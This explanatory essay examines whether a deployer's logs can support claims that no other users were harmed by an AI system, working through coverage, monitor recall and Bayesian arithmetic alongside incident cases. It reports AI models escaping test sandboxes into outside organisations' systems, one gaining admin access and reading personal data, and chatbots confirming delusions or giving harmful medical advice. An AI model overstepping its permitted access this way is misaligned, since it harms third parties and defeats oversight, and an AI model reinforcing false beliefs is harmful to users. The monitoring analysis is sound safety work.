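# What deployment logs can and cannot establish about the absence of harm

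## The claim that no other user was affected

A deployment log is the stored record of an AI system's use. The deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its users, keeps these records for purposes like billing and debugging, and consults them when something goes wrong. Suppose a deployer's chatbot has held 100 million conversations, and one user shares a conversation in which it advised them to stop taking a prescribed medicine. They followed the advice and ended up in hospital. The deployer investigates and announces that no one else was affected. This claim covers the other 99,999,999 conversations, almost none of which anyone has read, and what their users did afterwards.

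In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a graduate student in Michigan who wanted help with homework to "please die", according to CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*. A Google spokesperson told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that this "appears to be an isolated incident, specific to this conversation", and that the company was still investigating. Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot tells user to 'please die'* reported that Google later said an investigation had found an isolated incident and no systemic problem. Google may well have been right, but it made the first statement before the investigation ended, so it could not have based that statement on the findings.

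### Logs and monitors

A full record of a conversation includes the user's prompts, the model's outputs, any calls the model made to outside tools such as a search engine, the times, and an account identifier. Many logs hold less. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, defines fields for AI systems that cover chat history, tool calls and the scores an automatic evaluator gives a response. But its *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* makes the event that stores prompts and outputs optional. A deployer can therefore follow the standard and have a log with times, error codes and conversation identifiers but no text that a reviewer could check for problems such as bad medical advice.

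The EU AI Act's logging rule does not prescribe specific fields either, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, though logs must be kept for at least six months. High-risk systems must allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The rule starts to apply in December 2027 for some of these systems and in August 2028 for the rest, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

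Nobody can read 100 million conversations, so deployers use a monitor, which is an automated classifier or a second language model that flags records that look like failures. People then check some of the flagged records, but this step may have very few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

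### Failure, exposure and harm

"Affected" is a loose word that could refer to failure, exposure or harm. A failure is a defined kind of wrong behaviour by the system, whether or not anyone suffers from it. In the running example, it is the advice to stop a prescribed medicine. An exposure is an occasion when a user could have encountered the failure. The exposures are the conversations about medicines if only those can trigger the failure, or all 100 million conversations if the deployer does not know what triggers it. Harm is damage to a person or organisation, here the hospital stay, and it may happen outside what the log records.

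In practice, the users who encounter a particular failure are not always the users who are harmed. Someone who is wrongly advised to stop a medicine may ignore the advice and come to no harm. If the chatbot instead tells a user to double the dose, that user may be seriously harmed, and a search for advice to *stop* a medicine will miss the conversation.

How much counts as harm is also a choice. The AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, separates incidents, which caused harm, from hazards, which could have. An automatically generated classification in OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) treats an outage of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as an incident because thousands of users lost a service, although nobody reported physical harm. By that standard, a deployer whose chatbot went down for an afternoon could not say that no one was affected,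 but it could say so far more easily if it counted only hospital stays.

### Measuring a search

In this invented example, the deployer has searchable records for only 90 million of its 100 million conversations, because users deleted the rest. Exactly 1,000 of those records contain the failure, though in reality nobody would know that number. The monitor reads all 90 million records.

| | Failure present | Failure absent | Total |
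|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 89,995,800 | 89,996,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 89,999,000 | 90,000,000 |

Coverage is the share of exposures that have a searchable record. If every conversation counts as an exposure, coverage here is 90%. Prevalence is the share of records in which the failure occurs, about 1 in 90,000. Prevalence per user would be a different number, since one person can hold many conversations. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of true cases that the monitor flags, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are true cases, here 800 of 4,000, or 20%, so a reviewer opens five records on average for each real failure.

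The deployer sees only the flagged row of the table. It can calculate precision by checking the 4,000 flags, but it can't calculate recall, because the 200 missed cases are among nearly 90 million records that nobody has opened. The table also leaves out the 10 million conversations that have no records. Coverage can also fall without the deployer noticing. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI learned from a customer that a fault had been dropping events from its audit logs.

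### Four statements

Deployers make several different statements after a failure, and readers tend to hear all of them as the strongest.

"We have had no other reports" cannot show how many users were affected without an estimate of how often people who encounter the failure recognise and report it. If one in a thousand does, a thousand cases would produce about one report. Reports that do arrive can also be hard to interpret. When users complained in August and early September 2025 that Anthropic's Claude was giving worse answers, the problem at first looked like normal variation but turned out to be three separate infrastructure bugs (InfoQ, 2025).

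"We searched and found none" reports the result of a search, so the deployer also needs to say which records it searched, by what method, and with what recall. After a security incident at Mixpanel, an outside analytics company, OpenAI wrote that it had "found no evidence of any effect" on systems or data beyond Mixpanel's own. That statement can be true even if undiscovered cases exist. In 2026, Anthropic looked for occasions on which its models had broken into outside systems. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one incident, which Anthropic found later. A subsequent scan of 481 million turned up no others as severe.

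To claim that "the rate is below X", a deployer needs a sample that represents the exposures, a known recall, and a calculation that turns the count into an upper limit. Even if the count is zero, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases examined, as Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) preregistered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at or above about 0.003%. They were careful to give a threshold and to list the traffic they left out, including business accounts and conversations with file attachments. But 0.003% of 100 million conversations is 3,000, so a deployer with that much traffic could truthfully report a rate just below the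 threshold even if there were nearly 3,000 other failures.

The claim that "no one else was affected" means that there were no other cases in any exposure and that no other user was harmed. Supporting it requires all the evidence needed to put a limit on the rate, plus evidence that there were no other cases at all. A low rate is not enough, because the number of cases grows with use.

### The argument behind the strongest statement

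A deployer that wants to get from its records to "no one else was affected" needs five premises.

1. The records cover every exposure.
2. The harm would show in a record.
3. The search would recognise it.
4. The deployer searched enough of the records.
5. Someone other than the deployer can check premises 1 to 4.

Outside checking differs from the other requirements because a deployer's claim about its users could be true even if nobody else could confirm it. But the deployer has an obvious interest in the answer and usually holds the only copy of the records, so without an outside check the public has little beyond the deployer's word to rely on.

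The probabilities for the remaining premises are multiplied together, so the result can be low even when each figure looks respectable. Suppose a record exists for 90% of exposures, 70% of harmful cases leave a recognisable trace in their record, the monitor flags 80% of those, and the deployer ran the monitor on half of the records. The chance that this search finds a given harmful case is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 25%.

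No company could establish all of this, so one could object that it asks too much. In ordinary speech, "no one else was affected" often seems to mean "no one else that we know of". But any deployer that means the longer phrase can use it, and a user deciding whether to see a doctor would act differently on the two.

### When finding nothing is evidence

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) warns medical researchers against treating a statistically non-significant finding as proof that a treatment makes no difference. Another essay, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, argues that a missing sign is always some evidence of absence, and that its strength depends on how likely the sign was to appear if there were something to find. The two are compatible, because finding nothing is good evidence of absence if the search would probably have found a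 case had one existed, and nearly worthless otherwise.

Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that another case exists, and let *d* be the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that another case exists is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Take *p* as 20%, and suppose the deployer has every record and searches all of them with a recall of 80%, so that *d* is 80% too. Picture 100 deployers in this position. Twenty of them have another case, and the search finds it for 16. The other 84 find nothing, and four of those 84 have a case they missed. Four in 84 is 4.8%, so about 5% remains. (This assumes that people check the flags and throw out the false alarms.)

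With the 25% chance of detection from the multiplication above, a search that finds nothing lowers the same 20% probability only to about 16%. The starting probability matters as much. A deployer with good reason to start at 90% would still be left with 64% after a search with 80% recall found nothing.

The search for Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in June 2009, illustrates the rule. Ships listened for 31 days for the beacons on the aircraft's two flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later mapped where the wreck might lie. They allowed for the possibility that the crash had destroyed the beacons, and they capped the sensors' detection probability at 0.9 because manufacturers' and operators' estimates had proved optimistic in past searches. That gave a 77% chance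 of hearing a beacon within range. The area the ships had covered therefore lost much of its probability but stayed on the map. Because of doubts about the beacons, the team also drew a second map that assumed neither had worked.

In 2011 searchers found the wreck after a week, in a high-probability part of the second map that the ships had already covered thoroughly. Investigators connected the one beacon they recovered to a charged battery, and it gave no signal. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), a published comment, points out that searchers would not have found the aircraft if they had ruled out the area as already searched. Just as both beacons probably failed together, a monitor that does not detect one style of harmful advice will miss every instance of it, and running the same monitor again will not help much.

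### Faults with a known trigger

Without reading any conversations, a deployer can sometimes tell which users a failure could not have affected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a bug in its coding tool. A change released on 26 March 2026 was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. It instead cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made the model forgetful. The bug affected two named models but not the company's API, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. From the code, the dates and the idle times, Anthropic can tell that the bug did not affect any session that was never idle for over an hour.

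The bound is only as reliable as the diagnosis. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and an unrelated change had hidden the bug in most command-line sessions. OpenAI faced a similar limit in March 2023, when a fault in a software library let some ChatGPT users see other people's data. The company found that the fault might have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in a nine-hour window, but believed that someone else had actually seen the data of far fewer. It also acknowledged that the same thing could have happened before that day, though it had confirmed no instance.

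Bad advice from a language model has no such trigger to look up. The model draws each output from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can give a sound answer thousands of times and then a dangerous one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. They found many prompts for which it is small but above zero, including prompts that the model nearly always refuses. If *n* prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and each gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad output is

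1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Suppose every conversation has a one in 100 million chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure among the other 99,999,999 conversations is about 63%. If a search of every record with 80% recall found no other failures, that chance would fall to about 18%, assuming the search's misses were independent of each other.

The deployer can use configuration records to identify which accounts used the model version concerned. This limits how many users could have been affected, but doesn't show how many were. The deployer can also run the reported prompt thousands of times to estimate its elicitation probability, but that estimate doesn't cover the different prompts other users typed. Risk across those prompts can be forecast only roughly. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse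 came within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for deciding whether to release a model, but it is much too coarse to distinguish one harmed user from none.

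## Whether the records cover everyone exposed

A search can find cases only in the records it reads. To say that its records cover every exposure, a deployer needs to know how many exposures there were. The deployer can't get that number from the log, because counting records leaves out any conversation that wasn't recorded.

Even a full count of conversations may miss some of the people exposed, because a failure can also affect people who never used the system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which one of the company's models published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. The owners of those systems may never have used Claude, so a list of user accounts might not have included them.

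### How records drop out of a search

A search of the logs can miss a conversation for several reasons. The system may never have recorded it, perhaps because someone set up a server without logging. A storage fault may have destroyed the record, or the deployer may have deleted it, since many deployers delete old records on a schedule. A customer or partner may hold the only copy, as can happen when a business runs a model on its own servers. Or the deployer may still have the record, but the search may exclude it because someone chose the wrong dates, product or type of event.

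The table follows an invented deployer, again with 100 million conversations, that can account for every loss.

| Stage | Conversations remaining | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Took place | 100,000,000 | |
| Record written | 99,000,000 | 1,000,000 on a server without logging |
| Record survived storage | 98,500,000 | 500,000 in a failed transfer |
| Record not yet expired | 91,000,000 | 7,500,000 past the deletion date |
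| Record held by the deployer | 85,000,000 | 6,000,000 held only by a business customer |
| Record returned by the query | 80,000,000 | 5,000,000 filed under a second name for the same model |

Coverage is 85%, because the deployer has searchable records for 85 million of the 100 million exposures. The query returned 80 million of those 85 million, so the sampling fraction is about 94%. A deployer that had forgotten the second model name would think the sampling fraction was 100%.

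Even a monitor that never missed a failure could find only the cases in those 80 million records. Suppose the deployer started with a 20% probability that another case existed, and that the case was equally likely to be in any of the 100 million conversations. Finding nothing would lower the probability to about 5%, the same as searching all 100 million conversations with 80% recall and finding nothing.

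Records tend to go missing in blocks rather than at random, such as everything from one server or everything before a certain date. Failures come in blocks too, because a faulty model version reaches only some users, and a single change can cause both the failures and the missing records. Suppose a deployer sends 1% of its traffic to a new model version on a new server, and someone forgets to turn on logging there. Coverage is 99%, but if only the new version gives the bad advice, the search cannot find a case, and the probability stays at 20%. An overall coverage figure is therefore not much use until the deployer breaks it down by model version, product and date.

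### Anthropic's searches, July to September 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that built some of the tests, knew that a misconfiguration had left the connection open in some of Irregular's tests.

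An exposure here was a test run with an open connection. Both companies had believed the connection was closed, so nobody could look up which runs were exposed. Anthropic had to work out which runs to include before it could look for break-ins. It reviewed 141,006 runs, identified three incidents on the second day, and published its findings on 30 July. The incidents involved six runs and three organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

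In that post, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 "evaluation runs where Claude could have obtained internet access" and identified three incidents. It did not claim that there were no others, and it said it would update the post, which reflected its current understanding, if details changed. Still, a reader could easily assume that the 141,006 runs were all the runs where Claude could have obtained internet access.

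The first scan missed a set of runs that had internet access, which Anthropic found in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluation organisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the omission to the scan's reliance on an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The company had chosen that method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. The missed set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, while the earliest incidents in the July post were from April.

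The July search missed the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model disabled its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it. It then entered an outside organisation's system, gained administrator-level access, changed account settings and read one person's personal information. It stopped only when it had used up its computing budget. Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than the other three, largely because the model had tried to give up, but for the organisation it was still a real intrusion.

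Anthropic could find the January incident because it still had the transcripts. A deployer that kept logs for only the six months required by the EU AI Act would have deleted a January record by August.

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, as well as training environments, the logs of subagents (copies of a model that work on parts of a larger task) and many evaluations outside cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and "no other cases of similar or worse severity". Four cases are far too few to estimate what share of incidents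 the scan would catch.

The September post also changed Anthropic's description of the first scan from runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access" to transcripts "in which we believed Claude could have obtained internet access". The later wording is more accurate, because the first scan covered only the runs that Anthropic thought might have a connection.

The form of the result also changed, from a count of incidents in July to a claim about severity in September. "No other cases of similar or worse severity" would be true even if there were hundreds of milder cases. That threshold may be sensible for a scan of 481 million transcripts, but the claim is weaker than saying that no other incidents occurred.

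The second search was larger, but it may not have covered every exposure either. Its count is about 3,400 times the first, but the units may differ, since one run can produce several transcripts if subagents keep their own logs. The search included "many" evaluations outside cybersecurity, but not necessarily all. The first stage would have missed any transcript that came from a run with an open connection but contained no sign of one. The post also leaves out an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had reported from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Outside testers may hold records that the developer doesn't have, so a full count of such incidents would need those too.

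These records came from evaluation and training, not customer traffic. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and the number of incidents is weak evidence of how often customers encounter anything similar. But a deployer investigating a failure also has to choose which products, versions and dates to search, and it may base that choice on the same mistaken belief that allowed the failure.

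Customer traffic could be easier to cover than Anthropic's tests, because a deployer may route all of it through one system that logs everything in the same format, while the tests ran in environments that several firms had built. But it is harder to cover in other ways, because users delete conversations and business customers keep some records to themselves.

### OpenAI's missing audit events

Anthropic's missed transcripts existed, but in the fault that OpenAI found in February 2026, the system had never written the records. They belonged in an audit log for business customers, which lists administrative actions such as creating an API key (a credential that lets software use the models), adding a user or changing a usage limit. The log doesn't contain prompts or outputs. A customer might check it to find out whether an intruder had created a key.

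According to OpenAI, the fault began in November 2025, when the company split one large service into several smaller ones. Each new service needed a configuration setting to publish audit events. One of them lacked the correct setting, so it dropped the audit events for every function that had moved to it. This affected 18 types of event. Customers could still create keys and add users, so the fault wasn't obvious.

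OpenAI's alerts should have caught this, but an unrelated fault in the same publishing path had disrupted the monitoring. The company also had no alert for a fall in the number of audit events, and without one, a service that has stopped logging looks much like one that nobody is using.

OpenAI learned of the gap from a customer, after roughly three months without noticing it. The company opened an incident on 19 February at 16:47 Pacific time, found error messages showing that the service was failing to write its audit events, and deployed a fix at 19:04.

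Recovering the lost events was much harder. OpenAI asked Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for detailed histories of changes to its databases, but Azure didn't have them. OpenAI's own change-tracking records were also incomplete. The company began to rebuild what it could from other stored data, but it couldn't recover some details. The rebuilt events don't show who acted or which IP address and key they used. For six types of event, OpenAI could recover only the latest update to each item.

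If an intruder changed a project's settings in January and an administrator changed them again in early February, the rebuilt log would contain only the February change, with no name attached. A customer who searched the log would find no sign of the intruder, but that would be very weak evidence that there was no intruder. OpenAI warned affected customers that some audit logs might be incomplete and suggested that they consult their own records for the period.

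This gap was easier to discover than a similar one in a chatbot's conversation log would be. Customers can read their own audit logs, and an administrator who has just created a key knows to expect an entry. Chatbot users normally can't see the deployer's log, so they can't notice that their conversation is missing from it.

### Okta's revised count

In 2023, Okta, a company that manages logins for other organisations, badly undercounted the customers affected by a breach, even though it had most of the records it needed. From 28 September to 17 October, an intruder with a stolen credential had access to files in Okta's customer support system. Some of the files contained session tokens, which let whoever holds them take over a logged-in session. The intruder used the tokens to hijack five customers' sessions.

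1Password, a password-manager company and Okta customer, reported suspicious activity on 29 September. Okta at first suspected that malware or phishing had compromised 1Password itself. It then failed to see the intruder's downloads in its logs for 14 days, according to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023). Opening a file from within a support case creates one type of log event, but the intruder had gone straight to a separate Files tab, which creates a different type with a different record ID. Okta was checking the events linked to support cases, so it missed the downloads.

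On 13 October another customer, the security company BeyondTrust, gave Okta an IP address that the intruder had used. Okta searched for the address and found the compromised account and the events it had overlooked. On 18 October Okta found that its results also lacked the final hours of the intruder's access, because some logs had arrived late. It ran the query again and found more downloaded files.

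Okta published its first public notice of the breach, *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023), on 20 October. In it Bradbury, then Okta's chief security officer, wrote that the company had notified every affected customer. If a customer had heard nothing, he wrote, "there is no impact to your Okta environment or your support tickets". On 3 November Okta put the number of affected customers at 134, less than 1% of a customer base that the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2023) gave as more than 18,000.

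On 29 November Okta announced that the intruder had also downloaded a report listing the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. TechTarget's *Okta* quotes a statement by Bradbury that the download affected all customers of the company's workforce and customer login products, except those in two government-grade environments with a separate support system.

Okta already knew about the report when it published the figure of 134. Its chief executive, Todd McKinnon, said on the company's earnings call (2023) that during the first investigation staff had done their own "quick run" of some of the intruder's reports and found little of interest. But the intruder had removed the filters from one report's template, so the downloaded version contained far more than the one Okta had generated. Staff realised this when they saw that the intruder's file was larger than theirs.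 Running the report without filters produced a considerably larger file, according to *IOTW*, an account of the breach on the security news site CS Hub.

The two counts measure different kinds of exposure. The intruder stole files from the 134 customers and in some cases used them to get into the customers' accounts. For 99.6% of the users in the report, the only contact details were a name and an email address, which would mainly help someone write convincing phishing emails. On a narrow reading, Bradbury's October assurance about environments and support tickets might still be true for most customers after the revision. But the statement that Okta had notified everyone affected could not be true, since by the company's own later account nearly all of its customers were affected.

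Okta corrected three errors in its investigation: it had checked the wrong type of event, searched before all the logs had arrived, and misjudged what a recorded action had exposed. An outside forensic firm, Stroz Friedberg, later found no evidence of malicious activity beyond what Okta had by then determined.

A deployer could repeat the last of these errors with an AI agent that exports data. If the log shows that the agent ran a database query but omits the result, the deployer has to rerun the query to see whose data it returned. By then someone may have changed the filters or the database.

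### Checks that expose gaps

The simplest check is to compare the number of records with a count from another source. A deployer usually has several such counts, including the number of requests its servers received and the usage it billed for. In the table above, a counter where conversations arrive would show 100 million and the log would hold 99 million, so the deployer would know a million records were missing even before it found the server responsible. The same comparison works at later stages. If storage holds 85 million records and the query returns 80 million, the deployer has to explain why the other five million are missing.

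The two counts have to come from separate systems. If the billing system gets its figures from the log, a conversation missing from the log will also be missing from the billing figures. Billing also leaves out free users, and one charge may cover many requests. Matching totals can mislead, since one fault might lose 200,000 records while another duplicates 200,000. It is safer to give each request an identifier on arrival and check that every identifier appears in the log.

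Network logs could have served as a second source for Anthropic's tests, because they record connections between machines regardless of any statement in the prompt about internet access. Anthropic acknowledged in July that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Sequence numbers can reveal missing records without a second source. Each server numbers its records in order, so if storage holds numbers 1 to 50,000 and 50,201 to 90,000, then 200 records are missing. The server has to assign the number when the event happens, because if it waits until the record is saved, a record that it fails to save leaves no gap. Numbering also can't reveal a loss at the end of the sequence until a later record arrives. Okta's missing final hours would have been a loss of this kind. To catch such losses sooner, each server can write a routine record every minute,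 even when nothing else is happening, so that a longer period without records indicates a fault.

A deployer can also create test records by having staff talk to the chatbot through ordinary accounts, note the times, and later check whether the search returns those conversations. If staff hold 300 test conversations with one product and the search returns them all, the rate of loss for that product is probably below 1%, by the same rule of three divided by the number of cases. The deployer needs to repeat the test for each product, region and model version, because logging can work on one server and fail on another. It should also check that the search doesn't exclude staff accounts, because otherwise every test record will look like a loss.

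After the incident, OpenAI addressed the weakness it had found by monitoring for unexpected drops in the log volume of each type of event. Monitoring each type separately matters because a rare type could disappear without much effect on the total. If a type makes up 0.1% of events, losing all of it lowers the total by 0.1%, far less than the ordinary variation from day to day.

Rare events are harder to monitor in this way. If an event normally occurs twice a week, and occurrences are independent, the chance of seeing none in four weeks is about one in 3,000, so silence is a strong sign of a fault. If it normally occurs once in four weeks, the chance is 37%, and silence is only weak evidence of one. An alert also needs a normal level to compare against, and a new server that has never logged anything has none. The alerts should run separately from the logging system, because otherwise one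 fault may disable both, much as a second fault disrupted OpenAI's monitoring.

None of these checks would have exposed Okta's mistake with the filtered report, because the download was logged. The size of the file revealed the mistake. A deployer can prepare for the same problem by logging the size of each tool call's result, or the number of customers in it, so that staff who later reconstruct the result can check whether theirs matches.

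The checks also work only for systems that the deployer thought to include. Anthropic found its missing transcripts because it had to reassemble a set for another purpose. A deployer can look for such gaps deliberately by having a second team list every system where the failure could have occurred, without seeing the first team's list, and then comparing the two.

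## Whether harm leaves a trace in the record

Suppose the deployer has recovered every missing record and can search all 100 million conversations. In one of them, the chatbot advised a user to stop taking a prescribed medicine. The log doesn't show the user's hospital stay unless the user later told the chatbot about it, and the deployer learned of the stay only because the user came forward. If another user followed similar advice and died, their record would end after the chatbot's last message, as most records do.

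### Where a failure or harm becomes visible

Some failures can be seen in the text of a single conversation. Others can be seen only by comparing the text with something else, and some harms never appear in the log.

| Where it is visible | Example | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| In the output | Text that the deployer prohibits, such as instructions for making a weapon | The conversation |
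| Against outside facts | A wrong dose, or a citation to a court case that doesn't exist | The conversation and a reliable reference |
| Across many conversations | A user's growing dependence on the chatbot, or a slight fall in the quality of answers | Many conversations, linked by user or by date |
| Outside the log | An injury, a financial loss, or harm to someone who never used the system | The person affected, or another organisation's records |

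One case can belong in several rows. When a chatbot tells a user to stop taking a medicine, the words "stop taking it" are in the output, so a monitor can find them. Whether they were bad advice depends on the medicine and on what the user's doctor had recommended, which the user may not have mentioned. The consequences are in the hospital's records. A deployer could find every conversation in which its chatbot gave this advice and still not know how many people it harmed.

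CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, an article about ChatGPT users and delusions, opens with Micky Small, who went to the beach one evening in April 2025 for a date with a writer named Aven, but nobody came. A chat log would show this only if she typed it in afterwards.

The calculation in the first section assumed that 70% of harmful cases leave a recognisable trace. A deployer can't get that figure from the log, because a harmful case without a trace looks the same in the log as a harmless conversation.

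### Signs of distress in ChatGPT conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this comes to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

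To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like, asked outside experts to review its definitions, and searched its traffic for matching conversations. It called the result an initial analysis that might "change materially" and warned that later figures might not be comparable. It explained that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the estimate.

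False alarms can make a rare condition look much more common than it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a share of 0.07%. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users would flag 630 users correctly and about 1,000 by mistake. The flagged share would be 0.16%, more than twice the true one. If the detector wrongly flagged one in 2,000 instead, the flagged share would fall to 0.11% without any change in the users. OpenAI may well correct for false alarms, but it didn't publish the precision or recall behind its estimates, so readers can't tell how far the true share might be from the 0.07% it reported.

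Even a perfect count of distressed users would not show how many users ChatGPT had harmed. The 0.15% would include someone who was already suicidal and whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a crisis line, as well as someone whose suicidal plans it encouraged. The count could also miss a user whose delusion grew over weeks of conversation but who asked only practical questions in the week of the count, or someone who took bad advice and came to harm without ever sounding distressed. To separate these cases, a researcher would need to know how each person was doing before and after using the chatbot, and how similar people fared without it.

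OpenAI also reported that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its guides. This may have helped many people, but OpenAI didn't measure whether users were better off. Whether a response falls short is also partly a matter of judgement, since clinicians who rated responses as desirable or undesirable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

The company has since also been criticized for how it handles the signals it does look for. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes an October 2026 report that found ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to alert parents to teenagers at risk of suicide. The lack of an alert is therefore not a reliable sign that a child is safe.

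### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring effects on users. The study analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for disempowerment, defined as a conversation leaving someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

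The most common severe problem was what the researchers call reality distortion potential, where Claude, for example, confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. In some of the conversations studied, Claude told users who believed they were victims of organised surveillance that the evidence was "CONFIRMED".

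The researchers mostly rated a conversation's potential to disempower someone, because they couldn't observe people's values and seldom saw what people did next. They compare this to a visit to the doctor, who controls both the prescription and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control gives the doctor the potential to disempower the patient, but whether it happens depends on how the doctor uses it.

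They also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or writing "I should have listened to my own intuition" after sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, about 720 of the 1.5 million, and of regretted or otherwise distorted actions in 0.018%, about 270. (Dividing 0.048% by 0.076% doesn't give the share of severe cases that ended in harm, because the researchers looked for actual harm in moderate cases too.)

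The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgements, but wrote that this "should not be interpreted as evidence of absence". Their method could detect actual disempowerment only when its signs appeared in the same conversation. Someone who regretted a message the next morning might never tell Claude, or might do so in a new conversation. For privacy reasons, the researchers analysed each conversation separately. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret.

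For these reasons Sharma and colleagues think their rates of actual disempowerment are probably a lower bound. That seems likely, but false alarms raise the measured rates. The classifiers made mistakes, and at rates this low a few hundred false alarms would change the results substantially.

The trend over time is also hard to interpret, partly because logs contain only the distress that users choose to disclose. In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and so did signs of vulnerability. The researchers couldn't tell whether users had become more vulnerable or more willing to disclose it, or whether vulnerable users had become more likely to leave ratings.

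Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average, even when they showed signs of having actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings are therefore a poor way for a deployer to find this kind of harm.

### Three bugs that users noticed first

Users are better placed to notice when a tool they rely on stops working properly. Their complaints about Claude in August and September 2025 brought three infrastructure bugs to light. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes a different fault in each.

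The routing bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a much longer context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After a routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers, the bug affected many more requests, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

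The corruption bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts, or obvious syntax errors into code. The selection bug sometimes removed the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) from the model's options. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next.

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics didn't show the problems users were complaining about. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it could still complete a test task after a bad step. Models that are working correctly also give poor answers sometimes, and the text of a poor answer doesn't show whether a bug caused it. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the reports seem contradictory. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Complaints rose sharply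 on 29 August, but Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to a change made that day.

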